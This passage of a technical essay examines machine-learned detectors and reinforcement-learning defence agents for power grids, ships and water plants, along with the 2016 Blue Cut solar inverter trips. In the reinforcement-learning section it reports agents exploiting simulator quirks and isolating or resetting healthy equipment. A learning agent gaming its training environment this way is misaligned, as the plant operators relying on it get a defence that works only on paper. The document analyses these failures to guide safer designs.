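The classifier would also be difficult to scale up. Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues expect that the number of training samples required will grow roughly exponentially with the number of measured quantities. They add that a network trained without examples of corrective actions may perform differently during load shedding or rerouting.

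### Thirty-two seconds and a quarter of a cycle

Grid power in North America runs at 60 cycles a second, so one cycle lasts 16.7 milliseconds. Under the standard that Bommareddy and colleagues worked to, a relay must react within a quarter of a cycle, or 4.167 milliseconds. HARMONIE's window is 32 seconds, which is 7,680 times as long.

The comparison is a little unfair because the window slides forward, so the classifier can in principle detect an event as soon as part of it enters the window, without waiting for 32 seconds of disturbance. Calzada and colleagues could process about one 30-second window per second and thought they could speed this up. But one second is still 60 cycles, and a disturbance that has just begun fills only a small part of the window, which may make it harder to recognise.

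A long window also delays the return to a normal label. The team labelled a window as disturbed if a disturbance occurred anywhere in it, so a correct classifier will keep reporting a brief attack for up to 32 seconds after it ends. If the label directly controlled a block or load shedding, the action could last too long even without a classification error.

Conventional relays therefore have to clear short circuits before the classifier can help. The classifier is better suited to slower problems, such as a line that gradually overheats after another line fails. Hossain-McKenzie and colleagues say that calculating corrective actions takes seconds or minutes, depending on the problem. On that timescale, an operator may sometimes have time to check the label as well.

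### From automatic response to alerts at a solar farm

Sandia's next system, griDNA, replaced the supervised classifier with an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses data and then tries to reconstruct it. The team trains it only on normal operation, so it reconstructs unfamiliar patterns badly, and a large reconstruction error indicates an anomaly. Shamina Hossain-McKenzie, who led both projects, told Tech Briefs in *How AI Can Protect the Electric Grid* that the system calculates a separate error for each feature. High errors on network features suggest a cyber event, high errors on electrical features suggest a physical one, and high errors on both suggest a combination.

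The software runs on a single-board computer about the size of a pack of cards, or on existing security equipment. Several units on one owner's network can share data to check whether an anomaly is spreading. Different owners exchange only results and alerts, so they do not have to reveal the layout of their systems.

The Sandia team tested griDNA with emulated grids and with real hardware connected to a simulator, then installed it at the Public Service Company of New Mexico's Prosperity solar farm. The field tests began in summer 2024, according to T&D World's *Sandia National Laboratories’ Research Team Develop AI Algorithms to Detect Physical Issues* (2025). Solar farms are a useful place to try a detector that compares network and electrical data, because inverters have tripped on false measurements even without an attack.

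The published descriptions consistently present griDNA as a monitor, and none mentions it opening a breaker, blocking traffic or changing an inverter's settings by itself. Sandia National Laboratories describes griDNA's function as "alerting operators and defenders", and the laboratory's announcement, *Protecting the grid with artificial intelligence*, says that operators will be able to detect and mitigate problems faster. *Sandia’s griDNA gives the grid a sixth sense at the edge* (Buntz, 2025) traces griDNA to an earlier Sandia system for both detecting and mitigating intrusions, but in the same article Hossain-McKenzie describes griDNA's output as information for the next steps.

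The solar farm trials therefore tested a learned detector that could raise alerts but had no authority to act on them. Sandia has published no detection or false-alarm rates from the site. It rates the technology at readiness level 8 on the usual nine-point scale, which measures the maturity of the whole system. That rating doesn't show that the alarms are accurate enough to trigger a protective action, a standard that an alert-only product doesn't have to meet.

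### Deciding whether a trip was genuine

A learned model can also act after a relay has tripped, when it has more time and data. Park, Girdhar and colleagues tested this arrangement on a simulated 14-bus grid connected to real relays and network switches (*Machine Learning Based Cyber System Restoration for IEC 61850 Based Digital Substations*, 2024).

In the main test, the attacker sends false measurements that imitate a short circuit. The relay responds as designed and opens the breaker within three cycles, although there is no fault. Over about the next three seconds, the control centre gathers voltages, frequencies, trip signals and breaker positions from every substation. A neural network then classifies the event as normal operation, one of ten types of fault, or a cyberattack. If it chooses cyberattack, network switches disconnect the compromised relay and connect a backup, using the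 same software-defined isolation as plant networks. In the test, normal current then returned.

Comparison with other substations reveals the attack, because a real short circuit disturbs voltages across the neighbouring grid, while false data confined to one substation does not. An attacker who could falsify data consistently across several substations would remove much of this evidence, but Park and colleagues assume the attack affects only one.

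They trained four types of model on 90 per cent of 6,400 simulated samples and validated them on the rest.

| Model | Accuracy (%) | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 95.75 | 90.39 | 90.30 |
| Support vector machine | 96.8 | 97.32 | 95.35 |
| K-nearest neighbours | 98.75 | 91.41 | 91.62 |
| Neural network | 99.75 | 98.85 | 98.84 |

Precision is the share of a model's labels that are correct, and recall is the share of true cases it finds. An accuracy of 99.75 per cent means one or two errors in the 640 validation samples. The team simulated faults on 20 lines, at four positions on each, with four fault impedances and ten fault types, for a total of 3,200 combinations. They also generated an attack for each combination, so attacks apparently made up about half of the data.

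On a real grid, short circuits from lightning, trees and worn equipment greatly outnumber attacks of this kind. Suppose there are 1,000 faults for every attack and the model mistakes 0.25 per cent of faults for attacks. It would then raise two or three false alarms for each real attack. That is far better than the tank detector's record, largely because this model runs its check only after a relay trips, instead of every minute.

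The division of authority also limits the harm from a mistake. The conventional relay still makes the initial trip, so the neural network cannot delay protection of a faulty line. If the neural network misclassifies a genuine fault as an attack and power returns to the line, the backup relay should trip again. Park and colleagues tested the backup by introducing a fault after the switchover, and the breaker opened within three cycles. After such a misclassification, the line would still carry a second burst of fault current, which could damage equipment or injure someone working near a fallen conductor. A safer design would switch to the backup relay automatically but leave reconnecting the line to an operator.

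If the classifier mislabels an attack as a fault, customers stay disconnected and the compromised relay stays in service. A backup relay helps only if the attacker can't compromise it by the same method.

### A learned decision sent to a relay

By 2026, engineers were testing learned models as part of the trip decision, though for ordinary faults, not cyberattacks. One laboratory trial concerned a three-ended 230-kilovolt line, where an 80-megavolt-ampere inverter-based plant joins an existing connection between two substations. Solar farms are the most common such plants.

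Relays often estimate the distance to a fault from the voltage and current at their own end of the line. Inverters make this harder because their electronics control the fault current, so it does not follow the same pattern as a conventional generator's. On this three-ended line, current from the third end also distorts the estimates at the other two. The line's main protection avoids the problem by comparing currents at all three ends, but it needs dedicated communication channels between them.

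The learned model is an alternative that does not depend on those channels. It runs in software outside the relay at the inverter plant and sends that relay its decision in a GOOSE message, a fast message type that substation devices use for trip signals. The engineers connected physical relays to a real-time simulation and tested them with faults on the protected line, where they should trip, and beyond it, where they should not.

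A learned model here can trip a breaker much more directly than HARMONIE's classifier could in its experiments. Its authority depends on the relay's logic. If the relay trips on the model's message alone, a single wrong decision can disconnect the plant. If the relay must also measure abnormal voltage or current itself, a false message has no effect during normal operation, but it can still disconnect the plant during a fault elsewhere on the grid, when those measurements are abnormal too.

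The model's message also needs protection, because an attacker who could forge it would not need to deceive the model. Park and colleagues include forged GOOSE messages among their attacks.

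## Agents that learn when to isolate or reset: a ship and two water tanks

In most of the designs described so far, a model learns to recognise trouble, but engineers decide the response in advance. Some researchers now let software learn the response as well.

The agents in this section are programs that learn by trial and error, a method called reinforcement learning. An agent observes a system, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that is higher for better results. Over many thousands of attempts, it adjusts its policy, the mapping from observations to actions, to increase the total reward. The designers choose the available actions and the reward, and the agent learns when to take each action.

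Learning when to isolate a device goes further than attaching a fixed rule to an alarm. An engineer can read a rule that isolates a PLC after two alarms and check it against a list of unsafe control actions. A learned policy is usually a neural network, with no such rule to read. It may isolate a device that has raised no alarm because a neighbouring device looks suspicious, or leave one running despite several alarms. That flexibility is also the attraction, since a policy can learn which alerts can usually be ignored and when waiting does more harm than acting.

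An agent learns partly from its mistakes, so researchers train it in a simulator instead of a working plant. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates et al., 2026), based on a workshop of 25 specialists, warns that an agent may succeed by exploiting quirks of a crude simulator and then behave unpredictably on a real network.

### A ship's control system

An integrated platform management system monitors and controls a ship's machinery, including its propulsion, power, steering and firefighting equipment. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024) introduced IPMSRL, an abstract simulator of such a system under attack. The simulated network links operator consoles, PLCs and switches to two critical systems, propulsion and chilled water.

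The attacker starts on one device, advances through up to twelve stages of infection there, and spreads to neighbouring devices. Each infected device then acts separately, so an infection that has spread is much harder to clear. Two agents defend the ship, and at each step each of them chooses one of four actions:

- contain, which takes a device out of operation so that the infection cannot spread from it;
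- eradicate, which removes the infection;
- recover, which returns the device to operation;
- wait.

For the two critical systems, the agents can only choose recover or wait. They therefore can't shut down the propulsion directly, but they can contain the consoles that operate it.

The agents win if they clear every infection and return every contained device to service within 50 steps. They lose if the attacker infects a critical system. Anything else is a draw.

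The team compared two versions of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common training algorithm that limits how much a policy can change in one update. PPO trains a policy alongside a critic, a second network that estimates future rewards. When each agent had its own critic, the average outcome reached 0.966 after a million steps, where 1 means a win every time. When the agents shared a critic, the average reached 1 after 800,000 steps. A million steps took about an hour.

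The choice of reward also affected how often the agents intervened. When the reward depended only on the state of the network, they still won almost every time but took about ten steps. Adding penalties for individual actions and a score for the final outcome cut this to about three. On a real ship, the extra steps could take consoles out of service unnecessarily.

### When alerts go missing

The agents learn about infections mainly from alerts, so Wilson and colleagues varied the probability that an infection would trigger one.

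| Chance of an alert | Average outcome | Average length (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.496 | 50.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.546 | 43.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.791 | 23.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.977 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.996 | 3.9 |
| 1 | 0.9995 | 3.3 |

The team reports that the agents won more than 97.5 per cent of episodes when the chance of an alert was 0.75. But the average outcome counts a draw as half a win, so an average of 0.977 could mean 95.4 per cent wins and no losses, or 97.7 per cent wins and 2.3 per cent losses. The second case would be worse for the ship despite having more wins, because every loss means the attacker reached the propulsion or the chilled water.

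With no alerts, nearly every episode was a draw. This may be a worse result than it looks, because an episode can count as a draw even if many of the ship's consoles are still contained when time runs out.

More importantly, alerts in this experiment could be missing but never false, so the results don't show how often the agents would isolate healthy equipment on a ship with an ordinary, noisy detector.

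### Forbidding some actions outright

The follow-up study, *Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (Wilson, Holmes and colleagues, 2024), added false alerts and trained a single agent in easy, medium and hard versions of the simulator. In the hard version, every device has a 3 per cent chance of a false alert at each step. Real infections trigger an alert only 75 per cent of the time, some alerts arrive up to two steps late, and a quarter of the agent's actions fail. On a hypothetical ship with 20 devices, that false-alert rate would produce at least one false alert in 46 per cent of steps.

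The team tried action masking, which makes some actions unavailable. The policy network gives each action a score z, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

P(a) = exp(zₐ + mₐ) ÷ Σ exp(zⱼ + mⱼ)

The mask m is 0 for an allowed action and a very large negative number for a forbidden one. If "contain" scores 2 and "wait" scores 1, the agent contains the device 73 per cent of the time. Once the mask rules out containment, the probability of waiting rises to practically 100 per cent, whatever score the network gives containment.

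With input from a security specialist, the team chose five masks. The agent cannot:

- contain or eradicate on a device that has no alert;
- contain a device that is already contained;
- eradicate or recover on a device that is not contained;
- start an action on a device while another is in progress there;
- recover a critical system that is already online.

They also tried curriculum learning, in which training starts in the easy version and moves to the harder ones. For comparison, they wrote a fixed set of rules that contains, cleans and recovers devices, starting with those closest to a critical system. The table gives the average reward, which is close to 1 for a quick win and falls below zero as penalties accumulate.

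| Defender | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 0.988 | 0.883 | −1.895 |
| Plain PPO | 0.977 | 0.104 | −2.791 |
| PPO with masks | 0.977 | 0.816 | −0.743 |
| PPO with curriculum | not reported | not reported | −0.569 |
| PPO with both | not reported | not reported | 0.137 |

Masking helped and shortened training, but the fixed rules did better than the masked agent in the easy and medium versions. Learning had an advantage only when alerts were poor, probably because the rules could not distinguish false alerts from real ones. Even the best agent's reward of 0.137 was far below the rewards in the easy version, so false and late alerts remained a serious problem.

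These masks mostly rule out pointless actions, not dangerous ones. None of them depends on what the ship is doing, so a false alert could still lead the agent to contain a propulsion console as the ship enters a harbour. The third mask requires isolation before any clean-up. Wilson and colleagues left masks based on safety to future work. They also note that an agent trained with masks needs the same masks in operation, which makes the masking software part of the protection system.

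Most of the team worked at BMT, whose page *IPMSRL* still describes the simulator as a tool for early-stage prototyping and mentions no installation on a ship.

### Masks based on the physical process

Later work has added the missing physical check. *BALLAST*, the system with the mass-balance test for suspect sensors, also includes an agent that changes the plant's network addresses every few minutes so an attacker's map of the network goes out of date. Before each change, a neural network forecasts two tank levels and a pH reading. If the forecast comes too close to an alarm limit, a filter called a shield rejects the change, and the plant keeps the old addresses for another interval.

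*BALLAST* tested this on a simulation of the SWaT water plant and counted how often the defence itself pushed the process outside its limits. The defence caused no violations in 50 half-hour runs, compared with five for a similar learning agent that had no physical check. The shield prevented violations at every stage of training, whereas the same agent without it caused up to 12 per episode early on and still caused two or three later.

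That is good evidence for putting the limit outside the learned policy, but much weaker evidence about safety over a year. With only 50 runs, the true violation rate could be as high as 5.8 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, or about 1,000 violations in a year of half-hour runs.

The forecast also covers only the next ten seconds. This may be enough for an address change, which takes a fraction of a second, but not for isolating a controller. In the solvent tank from the STPA-Sec example, closing the feed valve by mistake lowers the level by less than one percentage point in ten seconds, but the pump can run dry in two minutes. A shield with a ten-second forecast could therefore allow the valve to close.

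Keeping the old addresses is an easy fallback because the plant was already running on them. A shield for resets and isolations would need a different fallback, since doing nothing during an attack may be as dangerous as the rejected action.

*Adaptive Dynamic Security for Operational Technology Against AI-Powered Attacks* (Ghanem, 2026) more strictly separates proposing a change from deciding whether to make it. A learned policy proposes the change, and an independent shield either allows it or substitutes a safe action, such as extra monitoring. The reward also penalizes unsafe actions, but Ghanem does not rely on this because "a reward shaped to discourage unsafe actions is not a circuit that prevents them". High-impact actions still need a person's approval.

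In 1,000 simulated attacks on a factory with 74 devices, the attacker reached the physical process in 3.3 per cent of cases under the learned policy, 7.1 per cent under threshold-based rules and 24.7 per cent under the existing static defences. The learned policy raised 11 false positives a day and the rules raised 22. Because each false positive sends an event to an analyst, 11 a day may be tolerable, whereas the solvent tank can tolerate fewer than two false trips a year. The simulation is therefore much stronger evidence for a learned policy that adjusts monitoring and login checks than for one that closes valves.

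### False alerts on a more realistic network

The best test of false alerts comes from an office network rather than a plant. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained agents in a simulator and then tested them on a network of 37 virtual machines with real monitoring software, an automated attacker and simulated employees. Every 30 seconds, an agent could shut down a machine, cut it off from other parts of the network or wait. The penalty for each episode combined the harm from compromised machines with the service lost from machines the agent had disabled.

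One learned agent trained on clean alerts. Another trained with 1 per cent false alerts and 1 per cent missed ones. The team compared them with a fixed rule that responded to every alert, with five people experienced in reading security logs, and with no defence at all. These are the average costs with the simulated employees at work:

| Defender | Attacker on a direct path | Exploring attacker |
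|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Agent trained on clean alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |
| Agent trained on noisy alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
| Human operators | 2,956 | 2,875 |

Doing nothing cost less than any automated defence against the attacker that took a direct path. The agent trained on clean alerts limited the attack well, but about 89 per cent of its cost came from its own shutdowns and isolations. The simulated employees' ordinary work had triggered many of these actions.

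Training with noise more than halved that agent's total cost, mostly by making it wait more often. This takes little effort, and any agent meant for a plant should have it. But the people still did far better against the exploring attacker. There were only five of them, so their averages are rough. They also had two-hour episodes to work in, which is longer than a fast industrial process would allow.

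The penalty scale also favours restraint, because it gives heavy weight to keeping machines available. Nyberg and colleagues calculate that the harm from the direct attack would have to be weighted roughly 30 per cent more heavily before any agent did better than doing nothing. Operators of industrial plants usually value availability at least as highly.

### Two tanks and a hidden attacker

The same kind of agent has now controlled resets in an emulated plant. Le and Stadler built the plant from software containers. It has two water tanks, each with its own PLC, and three supervisory computers. The attacker starts in the office network and tries to disrupt the tanks.

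The defender cannot see how far the attack has progressed. Le and Stadler treat this as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard model for making a series of decisions when the true state is hidden. In their model, each supervisory computer is in one of five states:

- undiscovered by the attacker;
- discovered;
- scanned for weaknesses;
- exploited, so the attacker has access;
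- inspected, so the attacker has learned how it controls the PLCs.

Each tank process is either working or corrupted, and the attacker can corrupt one only through an inspected computer. The hidden state also includes the attacker's latest action, which gives 7,500 combinations in all.

Every 30 seconds, the defender receives six packet counts: one for traffic between the subnets, three for traffic between the office network and each supervisory computer, and two for traffic between the supervisory computers and each PLC. It receives no water levels, flows or valve positions, so a tank could be about to overflow without any change in the defender's observations, unless the cause also changed the traffic.

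The defender then does nothing, resets one supervisory computer, resets one tank process or resets everything. Training minimises the sum of these costs over 100 steps:

| State or action | Cost |
|---|---|
| Computer undiscovered or discovered | 0 per step |
| Computer scanned | 0.2 per step |
| Computer exploited | 1.5 per step |
| Computer inspected | 3.5 per step |
| Tank process corrupted | 10 per step |
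| Resetting one computer | 2 |
| Resetting one tank process | 3 |
| Resetting everything | 12 |

### From packet counts to a belief

The strongest of the learned defenders acts on a belief, meaning a probability for each possible hidden state. After each step, it updates the belief with Bayes' rule:

b′(s) = (1/η) × Z(o | s, d) × Σ T(s | r, d) b(r)

The sum runs over every state r the system might have been in before. T is the probability of moving from r to s after the defender's action d, Z is the probability of the new packet counts o in state s, and η scales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the model predicts a 5 per cent chance that the attacker is tampering with a tank, and the latest counts are eight times as likely during tampering as otherwise. The updated probability is 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.95), or about 30 per cent.

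Calculating the exact probability of every state would take too long, so the software tracks 500 sampled guesses about the whole system, a method called particle filtering. If the first tank is corrupted in 150 of the 500 guesses, the estimated probability that it is corrupted is 30 per cent. The policy receives these probabilities for each computer, each tank and the attacker's last action.

Le and Stadler recorded traffic for 14 days, in 40,000 periods of 30 seconds, to learn how it varies. Measuring every combination of hidden state and defensive action would have taken about 100 million periods, or roughly a century, so they assumed that the packet counts depend only on what the attacker is doing at the time.

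This makes the problem manageable but leaves out two things that matter to a defender with authority to act. First, once an attacker has corrupted a tank and gone quiet, the counts no longer help distinguish that tank from a healthy one. Second, a reset creates traffic because the supervisory computers have to reconnect to the PLC at its new address. The simplified model cannot represent that traffic as the defender's doing, so the defender could mistake the effects of its own reset for another attack.

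### How the learned defenders performed

Le and Stadler trained the defenders in a fast simulator, which took about an hour, then tested them on the emulated plant. One type of attacker took the shortest route to the tanks, another explored the network first, and the third avoided recently reset devices. Each defender faced each attacker in 20 emulated episodes, each lasting 100 steps, or 50 minutes.

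The belief-based defender performed almost as well as an idealised one that could see the true state and the attacker's actions, and better than two simpler defenders that used raw packet counts. Of those two, the one given only the latest counts tended to do better than the one given the last four sets, so the belief-based defender's advantage came from its model of the attack and not just from a longer history.

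This is a strong result for such limited observations, and the emulation used real network traffic. But the result applies only to one small plant and to attackers the defender had trained against. Costs were somewhat higher in the emulation than in the simulator, as Le and Stadler expected.

The study's most important omission is a long run without an attacker, which would show how often the defender resets healthy equipment. All the reported tests include an attacker, so the defender faces an attack in every 50 minutes of plant time. If a real plant is attacked once in ten years, the tests include attacks about 100,000 times too often.

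### Resetting a process at 30 per cent

The learned policy contains no readable threshold, but the fixed rule that Le and Stadler used as a baseline does. That rule resets a process when the probability that it is corrupted, multiplied by the cost of corruption (10), exceeds the cost of a reset (3), which happens once the probability passes 30 per cent. This is the c/L rule from the solvent tank, with c = 3 and L = 10.

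That is a low threshold for resetting a process that may be healthy. If the beliefs are accurate, about 70 per cent of the resets made just above it interrupt a process that was working properly. Even at a belief of 60 per cent, 40 per cent of resets are unnecessary.

Over a longer period, the same costs justify resetting at an even lower probability of corruption. If the defender could learn the truth by waiting one step, waiting would add 13 to the total cost for a corrupted process (10 for another step of corruption and 3 for the reset) and nothing for a healthy one. Resetting now adds 3 either way, so it is better when the probability of corruption is above 3/13, or 23 per cent. If learning the truth took five steps, the threshold would fall to about 6 per cent. A learned policy that minimises the total cost may therefore reset healthy processes more readily than the 30 per cent rule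 would. The published results are total costs, which do not separate the cost of needless resets from that of corruption.

The baseline also does not reset a supervisory computer even when the probability that an attacker has access is 100%, because an exploited computer adds a penalty of 1.5 per step and a reset adds 2. The belief-based defender beat this rule against all three attackers in the simulator, but a rule that accounted for penalties in later steps would have been a harder test.

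What these agents learn depends on the cost table, and hand-written costs can mislead them. *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) compared detailed cost tables with simple rewards in two simulated office networks. In the first, the simple reward was +1 when no machine was compromised and −1 when all were, and it reduced the average number of compromised machines from 6.2 to 2.0. In the second, rewarding only a good state reduced the number slightly, from 1.41 to 1.29, but successful attacks on the operational server, the attacker's main target, rose from 0.03 to 0.28 per episode. A simpler reward is therefore no safer for a plant if it undervalues the machine that runs the process.

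The tank penalties have a similar problem, because they are the same for every 30 seconds of corruption. But in the solvent tank, an attacker who holds the feed valve open does no physical damage for eight minutes and then causes a spill. A reset also carries a penalty of 3 whether the tank is half full and steady or nearly empty during a start-up.

### Resets that take no time

Le and Stadler state that their model assumes actions take effect immediately, whereas real actions take varying amounts of time and affect the system after a delay. They also state that their work does not yet consider operational safety. The two limitations are connected because much of the danger in a reset comes from the time it takes.

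In the model, a reset always leaves the process working at the next step. It cannot make a tank overflow or run dry, so training never penalises a reset for either outcome. If restarting the solvent tank's PLC took 90 seconds and the feed valve stayed fully open meanwhile, the level would rise by 7.5 percentage points. If the valve instead closed during a start-up, with the tank 10 per cent full, the pump would lower the level to 2.5 per cent. The model allows a reset every 30 seconds, and a second reset at that point would run the pump dry.

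In the model, a reset also repairs a corrupted process no matter how long it has been corrupted. But restarting a PLC does not fix a tank that is already overflowing, and in *RISK* many attacks had already put the plant past recovery when the alarm sounded.

Even the order of moves within a step can change the results. When Bates and colleagues randomised whether the attacker or the defender moved first, the average number of compromised machines rose from 0.9 to 4.5 for agents trained with the best reward, and from 5.7 to 13.2 for those trained with the detailed cost table. Hicks and colleagues recommend giving actions realistic durations and letting them overlap. IPMSRL includes adjustable delays for the defenders' actions, but it has no physical process that could deteriorate during those delays.

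Le and Stadler plan to add safety constraints and test the method on an industrial testbed. One useful constraint would be a mask that blocks a PLC reset unless the tank can safely go without control for the whole restart. For a 90-second restart of its PLC, the solvent tank would need at least 0.75 cubic metres of liquid and 0.75 cubic metres of free space, plus a margin. The defender would then need a trustworthy level reading, which its six packet counts do not provide.

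## Automatic trips on false measurements: solar inverters in 2016

Many devices in the field can act on the same mistake at once, which simulations of one or two tanks can't show. In southern California on 16 August 2016, solar plants dropped nearly 1,200 megawatts (MW) of output during a wildfire. Most of the loss occurred because inverters, which convert the panels' direct current into the grid's alternating current, miscalculated the grid frequency and disconnected within moments.

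These inverters used fixed algorithms with fixed limits, not learned detectors, and nobody had attacked them. The case is still useful because it shows how automatic trips affect a real grid when many devices make the same measurement error.

### A fire under the power lines

The main account is NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017). NERC, which sets reliability standards for North American grids, investigated the event with WECC, its counterpart for the western region.

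The Blue Cut fire began in the Cajon Pass at 10:36 a.m. and soon reached a corridor of high-voltage lines. It caused 15 line faults that day, and solar output fell after four of them. The largest loss came at 11:45 a.m., after a short circuit between two phases of a 500-kilovolt line. Conventional protection cleared the fault in 2.49 cycles, or about 42 milliseconds, as it should. Clearing the fault did not cut off any solar plant, but solar output still fell by 1,178 MW.

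| Reason for stopping | Output lost | Was the measurement right? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated frequency below 57 hertz (Hz) | About 700 MW | No | After about five minutes |
| Voltage below 90 per cent of normal | About 450 MW | Yes | Gradually, over about two minutes |
| Excess current on the panel side | About 100 MW | Not established | Not reported |

The rounded figures add up to slightly more than the total. The true loss may have been larger, because the utility's monitoring system took a reading only about every four seconds. About two-thirds of the lost output came back within five minutes. The other 400 MW, at three plants, stayed off until the next day, reportedly because the grid operator had ordered them to curtail output.

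The false frequency reading accounts for roughly three-fifths of the loss. The inverters in the low-voltage group had correct readings, but their settings made them stop supplying current just when the grid needed it.

### How a jump in the wave became a false frequency

The lowest frequency recorded on the western grid that morning was 59.867 Hz, close to the normal 60. But each inverter calculates frequency only from the voltage at its own terminals, using a control routine called a phase-locked loop to track how fast the voltage wave advances.

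A short circuit can shift that wave abruptly, which engineers call a phase jump. One cycle is 360 degrees, so if the wave jumps back by φ degrees and the inverter measures over T seconds, the error in hertz is roughly

φ ÷ (360 × T).

Suppose the jump is 18 degrees. If the frequency is measured over one cycle, a sixtieth of a second, the error is 3 Hz, and a healthy 60 Hz grid appears to be at 57 Hz. Over 100 milliseconds, the error is only 0.5 Hz. A real phase-locked loop is more complicated, but a short window has the same effect.

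The inverters were set to trip if the calculated frequency stayed at or below 57 Hz for 10 milliseconds, which is less than one cycle and too short for the error to pass. To confirm the cause, manufacturers replayed the substations' recordings of the fault into their inverters. One model calculated a frequency very close to the 57 Hz limit.

The setting came partly from a misreading of NERC's standard. The standard's table for the western grid listed an "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz and below. NERC meant that a plant may disconnect at those frequencies if it has to protect its equipment, but many manufacturers read this as a requirement to disconnect.

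### The trip as an unsafe control action

In STPA-Sec terms, the inverter is the controller, the trip is the control action, and the calculated frequency is part of the process model. The hazard is a shortage of generation large enough to lower the grid frequency until automatic schemes disconnect customers. The trip was unsafe in three ways.

The trip command was wrong because the true frequency was normal. Even if the low reading had been correct, tripping would have been questionable, since removing generation from a grid whose frequency is already low lowers the frequency further.

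The inverters also tripped too early, because their 10-millisecond timer could run out while the fault was still on the line and the wave was most distorted.

The inverters also stayed off too long. After tripping, they checked for about five minutes that voltage and frequency were normal before restarting, which is some 7,000 times as long as the fault itself.

A manual reset can make the last problem worse. In October 2017, another fire in the same region caused two faults, which reduced solar output by 682 MW and 937 MW. According to NERC and WECC's *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018), one manufacturer's inverters detected a reverse current and classed it as a major fault, which someone had to clear at the inverter. Those inverters stayed off for 81 minutes on average, although the currents were unlikely to have damaged anything. Requiring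 a person to release an isolation, as seemed sensible for the solvent tank, similarly prolongs the shutdown after a false alarm.

### What a delay cures and what it worsens

To prevent more false frequency trips, the manufacturer and California's grid operator agreed that the inverters should trip only after five seconds of low frequency or two seconds of high frequency. They also cut the restart delay to 150 seconds. Five seconds is about 120 times the length of the fault, so a brief distortion should no longer trip the inverters.

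A survey found that more than 6,200 MW of solar capacity, 37 per cent of the total that owners reported, was susceptible to the error. The delay worked for that manufacturer. By the time of the October 2017 fire, the manufacturer had corrected over 97 per cent of its transmission-connected inverters in the California operator's area, and no inverter tripped on frequency during the fire. Many tripped on voltage instead, because the delay had not fixed the same weakness in their voltage measurement. The inverters compared single samples with limits meant for a voltage averaged over a cycle. In one recording, the voltage exceeded 120 per cent of its normal peak for little more than a thousandth of a second.

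Waiting is also risky if the frequency has truly collapsed, because the inverter and any equipment the trip was meant to protect stay connected for five more seconds. Another danger is islanding, in which a fault cuts part of the local network off from the grid but nearby generators keep it live. This can injure repair crews who think the wires are dead. The older standard for small generators on local networks therefore favoured disconnecting quickly. NERC describes that standard's requirements as inherently in conflict with those for the main grid. Large solar plants faced both sets of requirements, because the US electrical code required inverters with a certification based on the small-generator standard.

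The best delay depends on where the device is and how many others behave like it. A quick trip may suit a small generator on a local line but not a plant of several hundred megawatts. Experts also revised their advice for a single grid. In June 2017, NERC recommended that inverters that had paused for low voltage return to full output within five seconds. By February 2018, early simulations had shown that taking more than half a second could cause stability problems over a wide area, so NERC and WECC shortened the recommended limit to half a second.

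A delay works only if the false signal ends before the delay does and it is still safe to respond to a real danger that late. Both conditions were easy to meet here because the distortion lasted milliseconds. They are much harder to meet for a learned detector on a process plant. A long start-up or a permanent change in operation would outlast any delay that fits within the solvent tank's eight minutes.

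### One error in many devices

Suppose ten solar plants of 100 MW each trip wrongly on one line fault in a hundred. If their errors are independent, the average loss is 10 MW per fault, and the chance of losing all ten plants at once is practically zero. If they share an error, so that the same faults trip all ten, the average loss is still 10 MW, but one fault in a hundred disconnects 1,000 MW at once. The false-trip rate measured on a single device is the same in both cases.

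The difference matters because grid operators hold enough reserve to cover their largest single loss, such as one big generating unit. A much larger simultaneous loss can set off automatic load shedding, though this did not happen in 2016. WECC simulated an extreme case in which every inverter with a terminal voltage below 90 per cent tripped after a fault. In that simulation, the grid lost about 7,200 MW and the frequency fell to 59.37 Hz, low enough to trigger load shedding. In a separate simulation by the utility, Southern California Edison, the grid lost about 5,600 MW and the frequency stayed high enough to avoid load shedding. NERC considered the extreme case highly unlikely, because inverters do not generally trip at that voltage.

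Variety among the inverters limited the damage. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) reports that investigators had data from 26 solar sites and ten inverter manufacturers, and that only one of those manufacturers' inverters tripped on false frequency measurements.

But different manufacturers can make the same mistake if they work from the same document. NERC's *2021 Solar PV Disturbances in CAISO* (2022) records the same error in 2021 at two plants whose inverters came from other makers. One plant tripped on a 61.7 Hz reading that lasted one millisecond, and its limit was set exactly at the boundary in NERC's standard. The other tripped at 59.3 Hz after 20 milliseconds. By then a footnote in the standard required inverters to calculate frequency over a window, typically 50 to 100 milliseconds, but NERC concluded that people were probably overlooking or ignoring it.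 The losses were small, about 75 MW over three disturbances, but they came five years after the fire and four years after an industry-wide alert. The US energy regulator, FERC, issued its final rule requiring such plants to stay connected through disturbances, *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025), almost nine years after the fire.

Large electricity users can also disconnect from the grid at the same time. Owens (2026), in *Data centers can vanish from the grid in seconds*, discusses the loss of more than 3,000 MW of data-centre demand in Virginia, over two and a half times the Blue Cut loss. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, cites a 2024 precedent that NERC had already investigated. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and the regional grid operator PJM each sent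 the federal regulator proposals on such loads in November 2026.

### A software update at the Hatch nuclear plant

A device can also affect a trip even if nobody meant to give it that authority. On 7 March 2008, Unit 2 of the Hatch nuclear plant in Georgia shut down automatically from full power and stayed down for 48 hours. Krebs (2008), in the *Washington Post*, traced the shutdown to a software update that an engineer had installed on a computer on the plant's business network. The computer monitored chemical and diagnostic data from one of the main control systems, and the update was meant to synchronise the data on both systems.

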